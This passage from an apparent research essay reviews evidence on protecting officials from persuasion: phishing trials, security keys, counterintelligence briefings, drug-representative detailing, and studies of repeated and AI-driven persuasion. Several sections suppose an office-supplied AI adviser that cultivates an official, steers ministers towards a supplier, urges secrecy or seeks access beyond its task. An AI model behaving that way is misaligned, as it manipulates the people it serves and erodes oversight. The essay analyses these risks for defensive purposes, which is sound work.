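*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial at a Swiss company, in which training did help somewhat. The researchers sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Among people who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) entered their details all three times, compared with 0.7% (one person) of those who saw a training page. A third group got no lesson, only an email warning that another failure would mean compulsory training, with their manager copied in. This group did about as well as the group that saw the training page, and clicked less often.

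The researchers conclude that the benefit came from the reminder rather than the content of the lesson. This could also explain why their result was better than the 15-month trial's. A reminder that keeps people alert for a few weeks can cover much of a six-week test, but its effect will have faded before the next email when emails arrive about two months apart. The monthly emails at UC San Diego Health fall between these two cases, and so does the size of the benefit there. Three trials are too few to confirm this pattern, and they differed in other ways.

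Older studies were often more favourable. *School of Phish*, a 2009 study of 515 people by Kumaraguru and colleagues, found that participants still remembered what they had learned after 28 days. Many other early experiments took place in laboratories, with volunteers who had agreed to spend time on a lesson. Volunteers in one such study spent 15 minutes on it, whereas the median time at UC San Diego Health was 10 seconds or less for every type of lesson.

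Some favourable results come from comparing staff with their own earlier performance. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous training reduced susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months of a January baseline. That period ends in summer, when people clicked less, according to the same study, because many were on holiday and left emails unread. Differences between emails can distort such comparisons even more. If the medical centre had sent everyone the vacation message in January and the password message in August, its click rate would have fallen by 94% without any training.

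A randomised control group removes this problem, and the large trials that had one found a small benefit, no benefit or even harm. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) also reports that training was ineffective among 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a much larger benefit would not protect someone for long against an attacker who keeps trying. If each message has the same chance p of succeeding, and the outcome of one does not affect the next, the chance of at least one success in n messages is

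P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a person falls for each message with probability p, their chance of resisting all n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who falls for 5% of messages has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of resisting 20 in a row, so the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the rate to 2.5% would be an extraordinary result for a training course, but the attacker would still have a 40% chance.

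| Chance per message | 8 messages | 20 messages | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 34% | 64% | 92% |
| 2.5% | 18% | 40% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Halving the rate roughly doubles the number of messages an attacker needs. This helps if messages are expensive or each failure risks exposing the attacker, but a language model can write another twenty messages for almost nothing.

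The formula overestimates how many people will click at least once because real attempts are not fully independent. Some people are much easier to fool than others and account for many of the repeated clicks. Employees in the 15-month trial clicked on 5.67% of emails, so the formula predicts that 37% of them would click at least once in eight emails, but only 32% did. At UC San Diego Health, it predicts about 64%, but the actual figure was 56%.

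Suppose half of an organisation's staff fall for 1% of messages and the other half for 9%. The average is 5%, but after 20 messages, 18% of the first half and 85% of the second would have fallen for at least one, or about 52% of all staff. An official in the careful half is much safer than the average implies. But he cannot easily know which half he is in, since most people think they are harder to fool than others. His rate also depends on the message, and an adaptive attacker will look for the kind that works on him.

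### Phishing written by AI

The emails in the trials by Lain and colleagues imitated mass campaigns and contained nothing personal about the recipient. A language model can now personalise each message cheaply. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which fake internal messages written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals. Even when its messages are only as effective as the professionals', a model makes attacks more dangerous because it can write to every employee separately.

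Knowing about phishing does not seem to make personalised AI-written phishing emails look suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants with moderate knowledge of phishing read emails that AI had written using people's public social media posts, and rated them as realistic and not very suspicious. The more personalised an email seemed, the less suspicious it seemed (a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails).

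*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested messages with four levels of workplace personalisation. Participants found the most personalised messages more convincing and more often said they would click. Those who would not click were less likely to report these messages and more likely to just delete them. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious, so an attacker with poor information may do better with a generic message. A system that reads an official's correspondence would rarely lack accurate, specific details.

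Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* knew the survey was about phishing and only said what they would do. The most convincing messages were also the only ones that mentioned a coworker, and that mention may have mattered more than the other personal details. None of these three papers appears to have compared trained with untrained staff, so it is still unknown how well training works against AI-written phishing. An expert interviewed by IEEE Transmitter (2025) believes that even security-aware people can no longer reliably tell such emails from real ones, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

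### Safeguards that do not rely on vigilance

Lain and colleagues also tested a cheaper measure in their 15-month trial. Some employees saw a short warning in their email program, above each fake message, that it looked suspicious. These employees clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in a group of about the same size that saw no warning. A longer warning that gave reasons was not significantly better. Like the warnings in *AI Watchdog*, these appeared when people had to decide. But the company put them only on its fake emails. In ordinary use they would also appear on some genuine messages, and employees might start to ignore them.

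Colleagues can also protect one another by reporting suspicious emails. In the same trial, about 10% of reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes of its delivery, soon enough for a security team to block a mass mailing before most people had opened it. This works because many people receive the same message. Nobody else sees a message written for one official or a private conversation with an AI adviser, so nobody else can report it.

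Ho and colleagues think an organisation with limited money would probably get more from technical safeguards, particularly hardware security keys and password managers. A security key is a small device that proves a user's identity by signing a request from the website. The signature is tied to the site's real address, so an imitation at another address cannot use it, even if the user is fooled. A password manager fills in a password only at the address where the user saved it, though the user can still copy it across by hand.

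A security key can bring the chance of a stolen login per message close to zero. In the last row of the table, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is only 5%. A key does not stop someone from downloading malware or agreeing to pay a false invoice, and Ho and colleagues note that these tools can be awkward to use.

A key would not protect an official from his own adviser, because the official is logged in to the genuine system and there is no false address to detect. The closest equivalent is a limit on what he can do alone, such as a rule that a second person must approve an order. If a persuader has a 5% chance of convincing each person on any one attempt, and their errors are independent, it has a 0.25% chance of convincing both on one attempt and about 5% over 20 attempts. If both people consult the same adviser, their errors are no longer independent, and the chance over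 20 attempts could be almost as high as the 64% for one person.

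## Counterintelligence briefings for officials

Foreign intelligence services resemble the trusted adviser more closely than phishers do. An intelligence officer, or someone working for one, may spend years getting to know a politician before asking for anything. Governments try to protect officials and staff with counterintelligence briefings. Some teach staff how such approaches usually work, while others warn an official about a particular person.

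### Elicitation and recruitment

Elicitation means drawing information out of people in seemingly ordinary conversation. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines it as collecting information that is not readily available, without raising suspicion that anyone wants specific facts. For example, someone at a conference might remark to a trade official that the new tariff is apparently coming in March. The official, who dislikes errors, might reply that June is more realistic, disclosing a date that nobody asked him for.

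Most elicitation techniques are common in professional life. The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), an advice sheet for American researchers, lists subtle questioning, professional requests, exploiting a person's expertise, and flattery. According to the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or DCSA (2021), elicitors often prefer to meet targets away from work, where people relax and may drink. They collect small pieces of information over a long period. The agency concedes that elicitation can be difficult to tell from a friendly conversation.

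Recruitment aims at a lasting relationship in which the target works for the foreign service, knowingly or not. It typically goes through four stages, shown here with an invented official who works on export controls:

1. Spotting: a recruiter finds her job title on a networking site.
2. Assessing: they talk by video about consulting work, and she mentions that her department has passed her over for promotion and that her mortgage has gone up.
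3. Befriending: the recruiter commissions a short paper on published policy, praises it and pays £600 within days. More papers follow, then a dinner.
4. Asking: a client would find it useful to know which way the minister is leaning.

Real headhunters and consultants also do everything in the first three stages, and journalists and lobbyists routinely ask the question in the fourth. By the fourth stage, refusing would disappoint someone she likes and cost her some income. She would also have to admit to herself that the earlier papers may not have been what they seemed. If she never told her employer about the papers, the recruiter can also use that against her.

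The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that Chinese intelligence was posing as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks to recruit federal employees during a period of mass layoffs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *China is trying to recruit current and former feds, intelligence document warns* (2025).

### General training and the duty to report

General training teaches people the warning signs and some ways to respond. An FBI security brief (2011) suggests changing the topic, answering a question with a question, giving vague or hypothetical replies, feigning ignorance and asking "Why?" It also advises people to prepare talking points and not to have such conversations alone.

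Britain's main campaign, the National Protective Security Authority's *Think Before You Link*, concerns approaches on social media. Its campaign pack gives four steps: recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to a security manager and remove the contact. The security writer Rowe quotes the campaign's message that no one is immune and "It could happen to you." This addresses the illusion of invulnerability, but only by telling people they are vulnerable. Sagarin and colleagues found this less effective than letting people fall for a trick.

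Warning signs are of limited use to one person because most people who show them are innocent. Suppose an official has 500 professional contacts, 2 of whom work for a foreign service. If 80% of agents and 20% of ordinary contacts flatter her and ask for her expert opinion, then going by these signs she will on average suspect 1.6 agents and about 100 innocent people. Agents would make up less than 2% of her suspects, and if she avoided every suspect, she would lose a fifth of her contacts.

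Reporting a conversation lets someone with more information judge it. The Department of the Interior's *Elicitation Recruitment Brochure* tells staff to report suspicious conversations to a security officer and a counterintelligence specialist because elicitation is hard to recognise. A security office that hears about the same consultancy from eleven departments can see a pattern that no single official could.

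Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since 2017, also requires Americans with security clearances to report contact with anyone they know or suspect to be working for foreign intelligence. They must report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimate contact, even if nothing seems suspicious. Covering unsuspicious relationships is probably the directive's best feature, since a skilful agent's friendship will not seem suspicious. The directive applies to people who work for the executive branch, so it does not bind members of Congress, and it excludes the president and vice-president.

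### The FBI's warning to Eric Swalwell

A defensive briefing tells an official that a specific contact may be working for a foreign power. In the United States, the FBI often gives these briefings after an investigation identifies a target who may not know they are one. One of the best documented cases involves Eric Swalwell, then a Democratic congressman from California, and Christine Fang, a Chinese national whom American officials suspected of working for China's Ministry of State Security.

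According to Axios' *Suspected Chinese spy targeted California politicians*, Fang got to know Swalwell through a student association when he was a city councillor. She took part in fundraising for his 2014 re-election campaign and helped place at least one intern in his office. He joined the House Intelligence Committee in January 2015. Around 2015, investigators gave him a defensive briefing, and other politicians received briefings about Fang's links to Chinese intelligence and possible Chinese assets in their offices.

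Bill Harrison, then mayor of Fremont, told Axios that the FBI had described a Chinese strategy of befriending local politicians and seeing which of them rose to higher office. Knowing this helps officials understand why an intelligence service would take an interest in a mayor who has no secrets. But the FBI contacted Harrison in August 2015, after Fang had left the country.

An intelligence official told Axios that Swalwell cut off all ties immediately after the warning, and Newsday reports that Swalwell says the same. The warning may well have worked, but Fang left the United States in mid-2015, so the contact would probably have ended within months anyway. A politician also has reasons to drop a friend the FBI has warned him about, even if he thinks the suspicion is mistaken.

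Nobody can establish whether the friendship affected Swalwell's opinions on China. American officials did not believe Fang had received classified information. In files released in August 2026, the FBI found no violations of corruption law by Swalwell and no exchange of favours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *FBI files reveal former Rep. Eric Swalwell admitted relationship* (2026). His attorney said the files confirmed he had done nothing wrong. CBS News' *House Ethics Committee ends investigation into Rep. Eric Swalwell, taking no action* reported that the committee had also closed its inquiry. These inquiries looked for misconduct, but a friend can change someone's view of a country without either of them breaking a rule.

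The files also show how long a warning can take. Gillmore (2026), relying partly on an unnamed administration official, reports in *Docs* that the FBI began trying to recruit Fang in 2013, hoping to use her as a double agent without her knowledge. The FBI did not warn Swalwell until about 2015. Whatever its reasons for waiting, an earlier warning could have exposed that operation. An agency that knows about a threat may want to use the information in a way that conflicts with warning the target.

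### MI5's alerts to Parliament

In January 2022, the Speaker of the House of Commons emailed all parliamentarians an alert from MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, about the solicitor Christine Lee. MI5 said that she was knowingly engaging in political interference on behalf of the United Front Work Department, a body of the Chinese Communist Party, and had facilitated donations on behalf of foreign nationals. Lee took MI5 to court, and the judgment (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2024) describes the events before and after the alert.

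*The Times* reported in February 2017 that Lee's law firm was giving money to the Labour MP Barry Gardiner, noting that he had declared the payments and that there was no suggestion of impropriety. The firm continued to employ researchers for his office until June 2020, and Lee's son worked there until the alert. Parliamentary security staff suspended the son's clearance on the day MI5 issued the alert, and he resigned at about the same time. Gardiner said MI5 had told him that the improper funding it had identified did not relate to his office, and that it had no intelligence that the son knew of or was complicit in his mother's activity.

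The link between Lee's firm and Gardiner's office had therefore been public for almost five years. People seem to have changed their behaviour because of MI5's judgment about her purpose, which no MP could have worked out from the register of interests.

MPs could not check that judgment either. Lee argued that MI5 had its facts wrong, but the tribunal, which heard some of the evidence in closed session, upheld the alert as "a proportionate response to the threat she posed", according to the BBC's *MI5 alert on alleged China agent upheld by judges*. Naming one person avoids casting suspicion on many innocent contacts, but any mistake can seriously harm that person. Lee said she suffered severe depression and lost her bank account, and her firm received death threats. She also said British Chinese people shunned her for fear of being taken for Chinese agents too. After the Fang case, Congressman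 Ro Khanna similarly told Axios that overbroad surveillance could discourage Chinese Americans from taking part in politics.

In November 2025 MI5 warned parliamentarians and their staff about two headhunters. The Speaker's letter said the headhunters were using LinkedIn profiles to approach large numbers of people for China's Ministry of State Security (quoted in STV News, *MPs and Lords warned by MI5 over Chinese espionage using recruitment headhunters*). The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication" (PBS, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*). The MP Neil O'Brien said both headhunters had tried to contact his staff, according to LBC.

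O'Brien's reaction suggests that a named warning helps people recognise approaches they have already received. It is less useful against later ones, because a foreign service can abandon two profiles and create others, much as a persuader can switch to an argument the target has not prepared for. MI5 pointed to similar profiles it had not named. Ministers also promised, in the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*, security briefings for political parties and guidance to help election candidates recognise, resist and report suspicious activity, which would not depend on knowing the recruiter's name.

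### What researchers have tested

No government appears to have published a study of whether people who receive counterintelligence briefings disclose less, or turn down recruiters more often, than people who don't. Lesser and Coppes (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, call raising awareness "one of the most potent defenses". They may be right, but no published trial seems to have tested this.

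The published figures mostly describe the campaigns' reach. The Government Security Profession's *Think before you link to the civil service and beyond* (2021) reports that a short run of LinkedIn advertisements got over 85,000 views. The NPSA pack recommends evaluating the campaign with reporting statistics, which are closer to measuring an outcome but hard to interpret. Reports might rise because staff recognise more real approaches, because they receive more of them, or because they have become suspicious of ordinary headhunters.

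Figures on investigations and prosecutions are also hard to interpret. MI5's director general said in 2025 that the number of people under investigation for state threats had risen by 35% in a year, according to a letter from the security minister (Jarvis (2026), in *National Security (State Threats) Bill*). American indictments related to espionage also rose in 2025, but Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) notes that many of the offences began earlier and that the government may have pursued them more aggressively.

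The most relevant experiments come from psychologists who study how to get information out of people. Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War, chatted amiably with captured Allied airmen and gave the impression that he already knew most of what they could tell him. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag, Simon Oleszkiewicz and their colleagues turned his approach into a set of tactics. The interviewer is friendly, does not press for answers, seems well informed, offers claims for the source to confirm or deny, and shows no special interest in new information.

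In an experiment published in 2014, about 120 people played informants who knew details of a planned terrorist attack and were told to reveal neither too much nor too little. Those whose interviewer used Scharff's tactics gave away more new information than those who were asked ordinary open and direct questions. The Scharff group also underestimated how much new information they had revealed, while the other group overestimated it.

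The participants were role-playing in a short interview, so the effect may differ in size for real officials. But if officials also underestimate how much they have revealed, a rule requiring them to report when they think they have said too much will miss many of the cases it is meant for. This is another reason to base the duty to report on the type of relationship.

No published trial appears to have trained people to resist Scharff's tactics or those of a recruiter. A 2017 Dutch study by Marianne Junger and colleagues tested a simpler defense, a warning against disclosing personal information. The researchers asked shoppers to fill in a questionnaire that requested their email address and part of their bank account number. The warning did not reduce how much people disclosed, and more than four in ten of all participants gave the bank details. A one-off warning like this is much weaker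 than a personal briefing from the FBI, but fairly similar to a poster in an office corridor.

A large organisation could run a better test by choosing at random which of its offices go first in the 12-week live campaign set out in the NPSA pack. Its security team could then send invitations from invented consultancies to briefed and unbriefed staff and record who replied and what they disclosed. The test would also need some genuine invitations, to check whether briefed staff had started turning those down too. Many employers already deceive their staff in a similar way with simulated phishing.

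### When the office supplies the adviser

Official warnings about AI in this field have so far mostly treated it as a tool for human recruiters. When the FBI seized the web domains of fake consulting companies, an FBI official said that China's intelligence services were using AI-generated content to trick and recruit people with security clearances, according to the Justice Department. In 2023 guidance, the British government told civil servants not to put classified or sensitive information into public chatbots, but this was to prevent leaks. No official guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to address an AI system that itself cultivates an official over months of conversation.

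If the official's own office supplies the system, the stages of recruitment give little warning. He already has a reason to use the system, and his drafts and questions reveal what worries him. He comes to trust it because it is useful. The final stage, asking him for something, looks like the recommendation he asked for. A duty to report unusual contacts would not help, because the contact is authorised and sharing information with the system is part of his job.

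Elicitation also changes, because a persuader can use information to influence the person who gave it, whereas in espionage the information itself is usually the goal. If the official mentions to an AI system that he is afraid of being blamed for a delay, he reveals which argument is likely to move him. Like Scharff's sources, he may underestimate how much he has revealed, although he can reread the transcripts.

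Most of the FBI's advice on deflecting questions would make an AI adviser useless to an official, because it will give poor advice if his answers are vague or evasive. It still makes sense for him to ask "Why?" and to have a colleague present for important conversations.

An office could adapt the principle behind the American reporting rule by requiring officials to report certain kinds of exchange whether or not they seem manipulative, such as when the system suggests keeping something from a colleague or asks for access that the task does not require. It could also compare the logs of several ministers, a kind of record it does not have for their conversations with human friends. The comparison might reveal that the system has been steering all of them towards the same supplier, which each minister would have taken for ordinary advice.

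A warning that names a specific AI system would be harder to reproduce, because it requires evidence about that system. The developer, an outside tester or an intelligence service would be most likely to have that evidence, and any of them might have commercial or operational reasons to delay. Swalwell could respond to his warning by ending one friendship, but an official whose whole department relies on the system cannot easily stop using it, and a replacement from another supplier might run on the same underlying model.

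## Persuasion repeated over years, as with doctors and drug representatives

An official whose department relies on an AI system may hear from it every working day for years. Nobody has yet studied persuasion by an AI over such a period, but many studies have looked at doctors and the drug company representatives who visit them. These visits, which the industry calls detailing, resemble the official's situation in several ways. The representative is friendly and well informed, much of what they say is accurate, and the relationship can last for years. The doctor is an expert trained to read evidence, knows that the representative is selling something, and can end the visit at any time.

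### Doctors who think only their colleagues are influenced

Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, surveyed 105 doctors in training at an American university hospital. Of these, 61% said that contact with the drug industry did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed other doctors were equally unaffected. This is another example of the illusion of invulnerability, even though doctors have good professional reasons to avoid it.

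Prescribing records suggest that the doctors were right about their colleagues. The review *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* covers eight studies of representatives' visits. Five linked visits to more frequent prescribing, poorer prescribing, higher spending or earlier awareness of the promoted drugs. The other three found such links only for some drugs or types of contact. Gifts show a similar pattern. In 2016 DeJong and colleagues compared the prescriptions of almost 280,000 American doctors with records of meals that drug companies had bought them, which cost under $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted one meal connected with a drug prescribed it more often than doctors who had accepted none, and those who had accepted more meals prescribed it more often still.

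These are correlations, and a sensible representative will spend more time and money on doctors who already like the product. Academic detailing provides better evidence that visits change prescribing. In these programs, pharmacists or other trained visitors with nothing to sell use the representatives' method to promote independent evidence. *Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings* describes a trial that randomly assigned 435 doctors to receive either visits from pharmacists or written material. The visits changed prescribing, and doctors who had more follow-up visits tended to change more, though receptive doctors may have agreed to more visits. A doctor who learned to resist every visitor would therefore miss some good advice too.

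### Teaching doctors or keeping representatives out

Medical schools have tried to prepare students for this. In a course that Wilkes and Hoffman described in 2001, pharmacists played drug representatives and gave students a sales presentation, which the class then critiqued. Students were more critical of such presentations when surveyed twelve weeks later. Most evaluations of such teaching measure only attitudes or whether students liked the course, and no trial appears to have followed students until they were prescribing. Critical attitudes may not be enough, since most doctors in the survey by Steinman and colleagues already thought that marketing worked on their colleagues.

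A medical school's restrictions on drug marketing may affect students in ways that a course does not. Grande and colleagues (2009) randomly exposed some of 352 medical students to small items, such as clipboards, bearing the name of the cholesterol drug Lipitor. At a school that allowed such gifts, fourth-year students who saw the items had more favourable automatic associations with Lipitor. At a school that restricted marketing, the items had the opposite effect. Only exposure to the items was random, so other differences between the schools may explain the contrasting results.

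Evidence is mixed on whether such rules have lasting effects. King and colleagues (2013) found that doctors who had attended schools with gift restrictions later prescribed two of three newly marketed psychiatric drugs less often. A national survey by Yeh and colleagues (2015) found no association between schools' policies and how their graduates said they dealt with the industry as junior doctors.

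The largest study of restricting drug representatives' access to doctors is *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017). Between 2006 and 2012, 19 teaching hospitals in five American states limited representatives' visits. The study compared how 2,126 doctors at these hospitals and 24,593 doctors whose workplaces had no such policy prescribed 262 drugs. Promoted drugs had made up an average of 19.3% of the prescriptions in their class. After the restrictions, this share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or about 9% of its starting level. The share of unpromoted drugs rose.

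The change was statistically significant at 9 of the 19 hospitals. These included 8 of the 11 hospitals that had limited gifts, restricted representatives' access to the building and set penalties for violations, but only 1 of the 8 with weaker policies. Hospitals chose their own policies, so those with strict rules may also have had doctors who were more willing to change.

No trial has directly compared education with restricting drug representatives' access to doctors. Restricting access has better evidence because researchers have measured its effect on prescribing, though that effect is modest. Restricting access also does not depend on doctors noticing when someone is influencing them, which the Steinman survey suggests they are bad at.

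Restricting representatives' access to doctors also has drawbacks. The review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* reports that new medicines spread more slowly where representatives had less access. The delay saves money when the new drug is no better than the old one, but harms patients when it is better. Chressanthis and colleagues reported in 2012 that doctors who saw few representatives were also slower to react to a safety warning about a diabetes drug. Several of the researchers worked for a firm that advises drug companies on sales, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

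### Four explanations of how resistance wears down

None of these studies establishes why repeated visits work. "Wearing down" someone's resistance can describe at least four processes:

- Fatigue: resisting takes effort, and a tired person stops making it.
- Familiarity: a claim seems truer because the person has heard it before.
- Growing trust: the person checks less of what the persuader says as the relationship develops.
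- Accumulating arguments: each contact adds reasons, and eventually there are enough of them, or one that the person cannot answer.

Repeated persuasion may work through trust, accumulating arguments, familiarity or fatigue, which call for different defenses. Rest would help with fatigue but not with misplaced trust. The evidence is strongest for trust and accumulating arguments. Familiarity has a real but limited effect, and the best-known theory of fatigue has replicated poorly.

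### Fatigue and self-control

In an experiment in *Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998), people who had to eat radishes and leave a plate of chocolates alone gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who did not have to resist the chocolates. The researchers proposed that all acts of self-control draw on one limited resource, so using it for one task leaves less for the next. They called the resulting state ego depletion.

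Burkley (2008) applied this theory to persuasion in four studies. Resisting a message left people with less self-control for a later task, and people who had already used up self-control were easier to persuade, particularly by strong arguments. In *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007) suggest that this happens because counterarguing requires finding contradicting information and applying it to the message, which takes the same kind of mental control. If this is right, a persuader could win by making people argue until they are too tired to continue.

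The underlying theory, ego depletion, has since lost most of its support. A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests estimated the effect at d = 0.62. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,000 people, with a plan registered in advance, and found an effect of 0.04. In 2021, a second project led by Kathleen Vohs, who had long defended the theory, tested about 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06. The later estimates were most likely lower because journals had published the successes from many small studies and few of the failures.

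Neither project measured persuasion, so Burkley's result has not itself failed to replicate. But the results of the other persuasion studies are not very consistent. In *When attitudes and habits don't correspond*, which reports three experiments with 98 to 137 people each, depleted participants agreed more with a message but were no more likely to change their behaviour. Janssen and Fennis, in *Mindless resistance to persuasion*, found that low self-control could increase resistance when the situation offered a simple reason to say no. According to *Forewarned is forearmed*, depleted people who knew that an influence attempt was coming saved their remaining self-control for it. The theory is little help in predicting what an official will do at the end of a long meeting, because it allows tired people to be more persuadable, less persuadable or unaffected.

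Exhaustion from lost sleep made people more compliant in one experiment. Frenda and colleagues (2016) had 88 people do computer tasks and warned them not to press the Escape key. Half then stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked everyone to sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key. Of those who had slept, 18% signed, compared with 50% of those who had not. After a second request, the totals rose to 39% and 68%, so asking again also had a large effect on the rested group.

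### Police interrogations

Police interrogations are an extreme case of repeated pressure. Drizin and Leo (2004) collected 125 American cases in which a suspect confessed to a crime he provably did not commit. In the 44 cases where they knew the interrogation's length, the average was 16.3 hours. In a survey by Kassin and colleagues (2007), 631 police investigators estimated that their interrogations usually lasted 1.6 hours.

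The contrast overstates the effect of time alone. Innocent suspects who keep denying the crime often prolong the interrogation, so its length is partly a result of their resistance. The 125 cases are also only the ones that came to light, usually because the crime was serious, and police question people for longer about serious crimes. Nobody knows how many innocent suspects were questioned for 16 hours without confessing.

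Interrogation differs even more from advice. An official can close his laptop, but a suspect cannot leave. He may also be hungry and frightened, and may hear false claims about the evidence against him. Many people who confess falsely never believe they are guilty. They sign to end the interrogation and retract the confession soon afterwards, so they have complied under pressure without changing their minds. The parallel with advice is closest in a crisis, when an official may have slept for three hours, has to decide before morning, and finds the adviser still proposing the option he has rejected twice.

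### Hearing the same claim again

People rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated the size of the effect at a Cohen's d of between 0.4 and 0.5. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

Knowing the facts does not fully protect people from the effects of repetition. Fazio and colleagues (2015) tested false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made these statements seem truer even to people who correctly named the kilt in a separate test.

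Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure raised belief most, with each later one adding less. The effect also faded over time when Henderson and colleagues (2021) tested 567 people. On a seven-point scale, the advantage of repeated statements shrank from 0.68 points within the same session to 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. An adviser could renew the effect by repeating its claims daily.

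Repeating a whole argument can backfire. In Cacioppo and Petty's 1979 experiments, people agreed more with a message after hearing it three times than after hearing it once, but agreement fell after five times, apparently because they grew bored and started to object. A drug representative who recites the same pitch every month faces this problem, but a language model faces it much less because it can put the same claim into a new briefing on a new subject each time.

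Familiarity alone therefore seems unlikely to make a minister abandon a firm commitment. It could more plausibly make a doubtful figure feel like background knowledge. For example, an official who has read in thirty briefings that human authorisation delays a response by eleven minutes may stop wondering who measured the delay.

### Several attacks and more arguments

The communication researcher Bobi Ivanov and his colleagues tested whether one attack uses up the protection that inoculation gives. In an experiment published in 2009, they exposed people to more than one attack in succession and compared inoculation with supportive messages and with messages that tried to restore the attitude afterwards. Inoculation still gave some protection after the first attack, and a 2018 study supported the same conclusion. But the attacks were few and written beforehand, so the results are weak evidence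 of how well inoculation protects against a persuader who adapts.

Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the number of arguments matters when they compared AI with debaters and canvassers. They counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The AI made about 37 per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

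The researchers give three possible explanations for this, which their data cannot distinguish. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, a patient persuader would not need the AI's speed, because someone making 12 claims per conversation would reach 37 in about three conversations.

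It matters a great deal whether later conversations add to earlier ones. Suppose an official has one persuasive conversation a week on the same subject. Each moves him s points, and a fraction r of any shift survives until the following week. If the shifts simply add up, the total after n conversations is

total = s × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The large British experiments found an average shift of 9.4 points, and roughly 40% of the effect of talking to one of the models remained after a month. That corresponds to keeping about 80% of the effect each week (r = 0.8). If people had one conversation a week and each added another 9.4 points, the total shift would be 9.4 points after one conversation, 16.9 after two and about 28 after four. If each new conversation only restored what had faded, the total would never exceed 9.4.

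The true figure is probably between these, because the best arguments tend to come early and someone near the end of the scale has little room to move. It could be lower than 9.4 if people become annoyed. No published experiment appears to have measured it. The small study *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgment were still present two weeks after one contact, but its 47 returning participants had no further persuasive conversations in between. Its researchers call for longer studies to see whether such effects strengthen or fade.

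### Trust over repeated contacts with an AI

The first evidence on repeated contact seemed reassuring. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. A partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. On the first question, people followed the AI about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans. This advantage shrank by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth, while the human persuaders did not become less persuasive over the quiz.

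People's compliance fell by 1.6 points per question when the AI argued for wrong answers but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones, so they were not simply tiring of the AI. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while the AI argued for a wrong one, compliance on later questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. People seem to have noticed that the AI was misleading them and discounted its advice afterwards. A competent persuader would mislead rarely, so it would take longer to catch than an adviser that misleads half the time. The whole quiz also took place in one sitting.

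Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether a model's track record matters. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions with each student, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. Only some students were told the correct answer after each discussion.

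In the largest experiment, with 420 students, half of them saw only a one-line hint in place of a conversation. The fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations, it succeeded this often:

| The AI's earlier advice | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
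|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no statistically significant difference to how often the AI won (38% versus 48%). In an earlier experiment, where students were unsure about the last question, the AI won about 90% of the time without feedback, regardless of its record.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI starts high and is lost, not gained. That fits the experiment with uncertain students, in which the AI's success was already so high that it could hardly rise. More worryingly, the table suggests that confident people become easier to persuade when they can verify an AI's good record, which raised its success in talking students out of a correct belief from 38% to 67%. This comparison was not planned, but the experiment assigned feedback at random. A bare hint from an AI with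 the same record succeeded only 25% of the time, so most of the effect came from the record and the conversation together, not just from students copying a reliable source.

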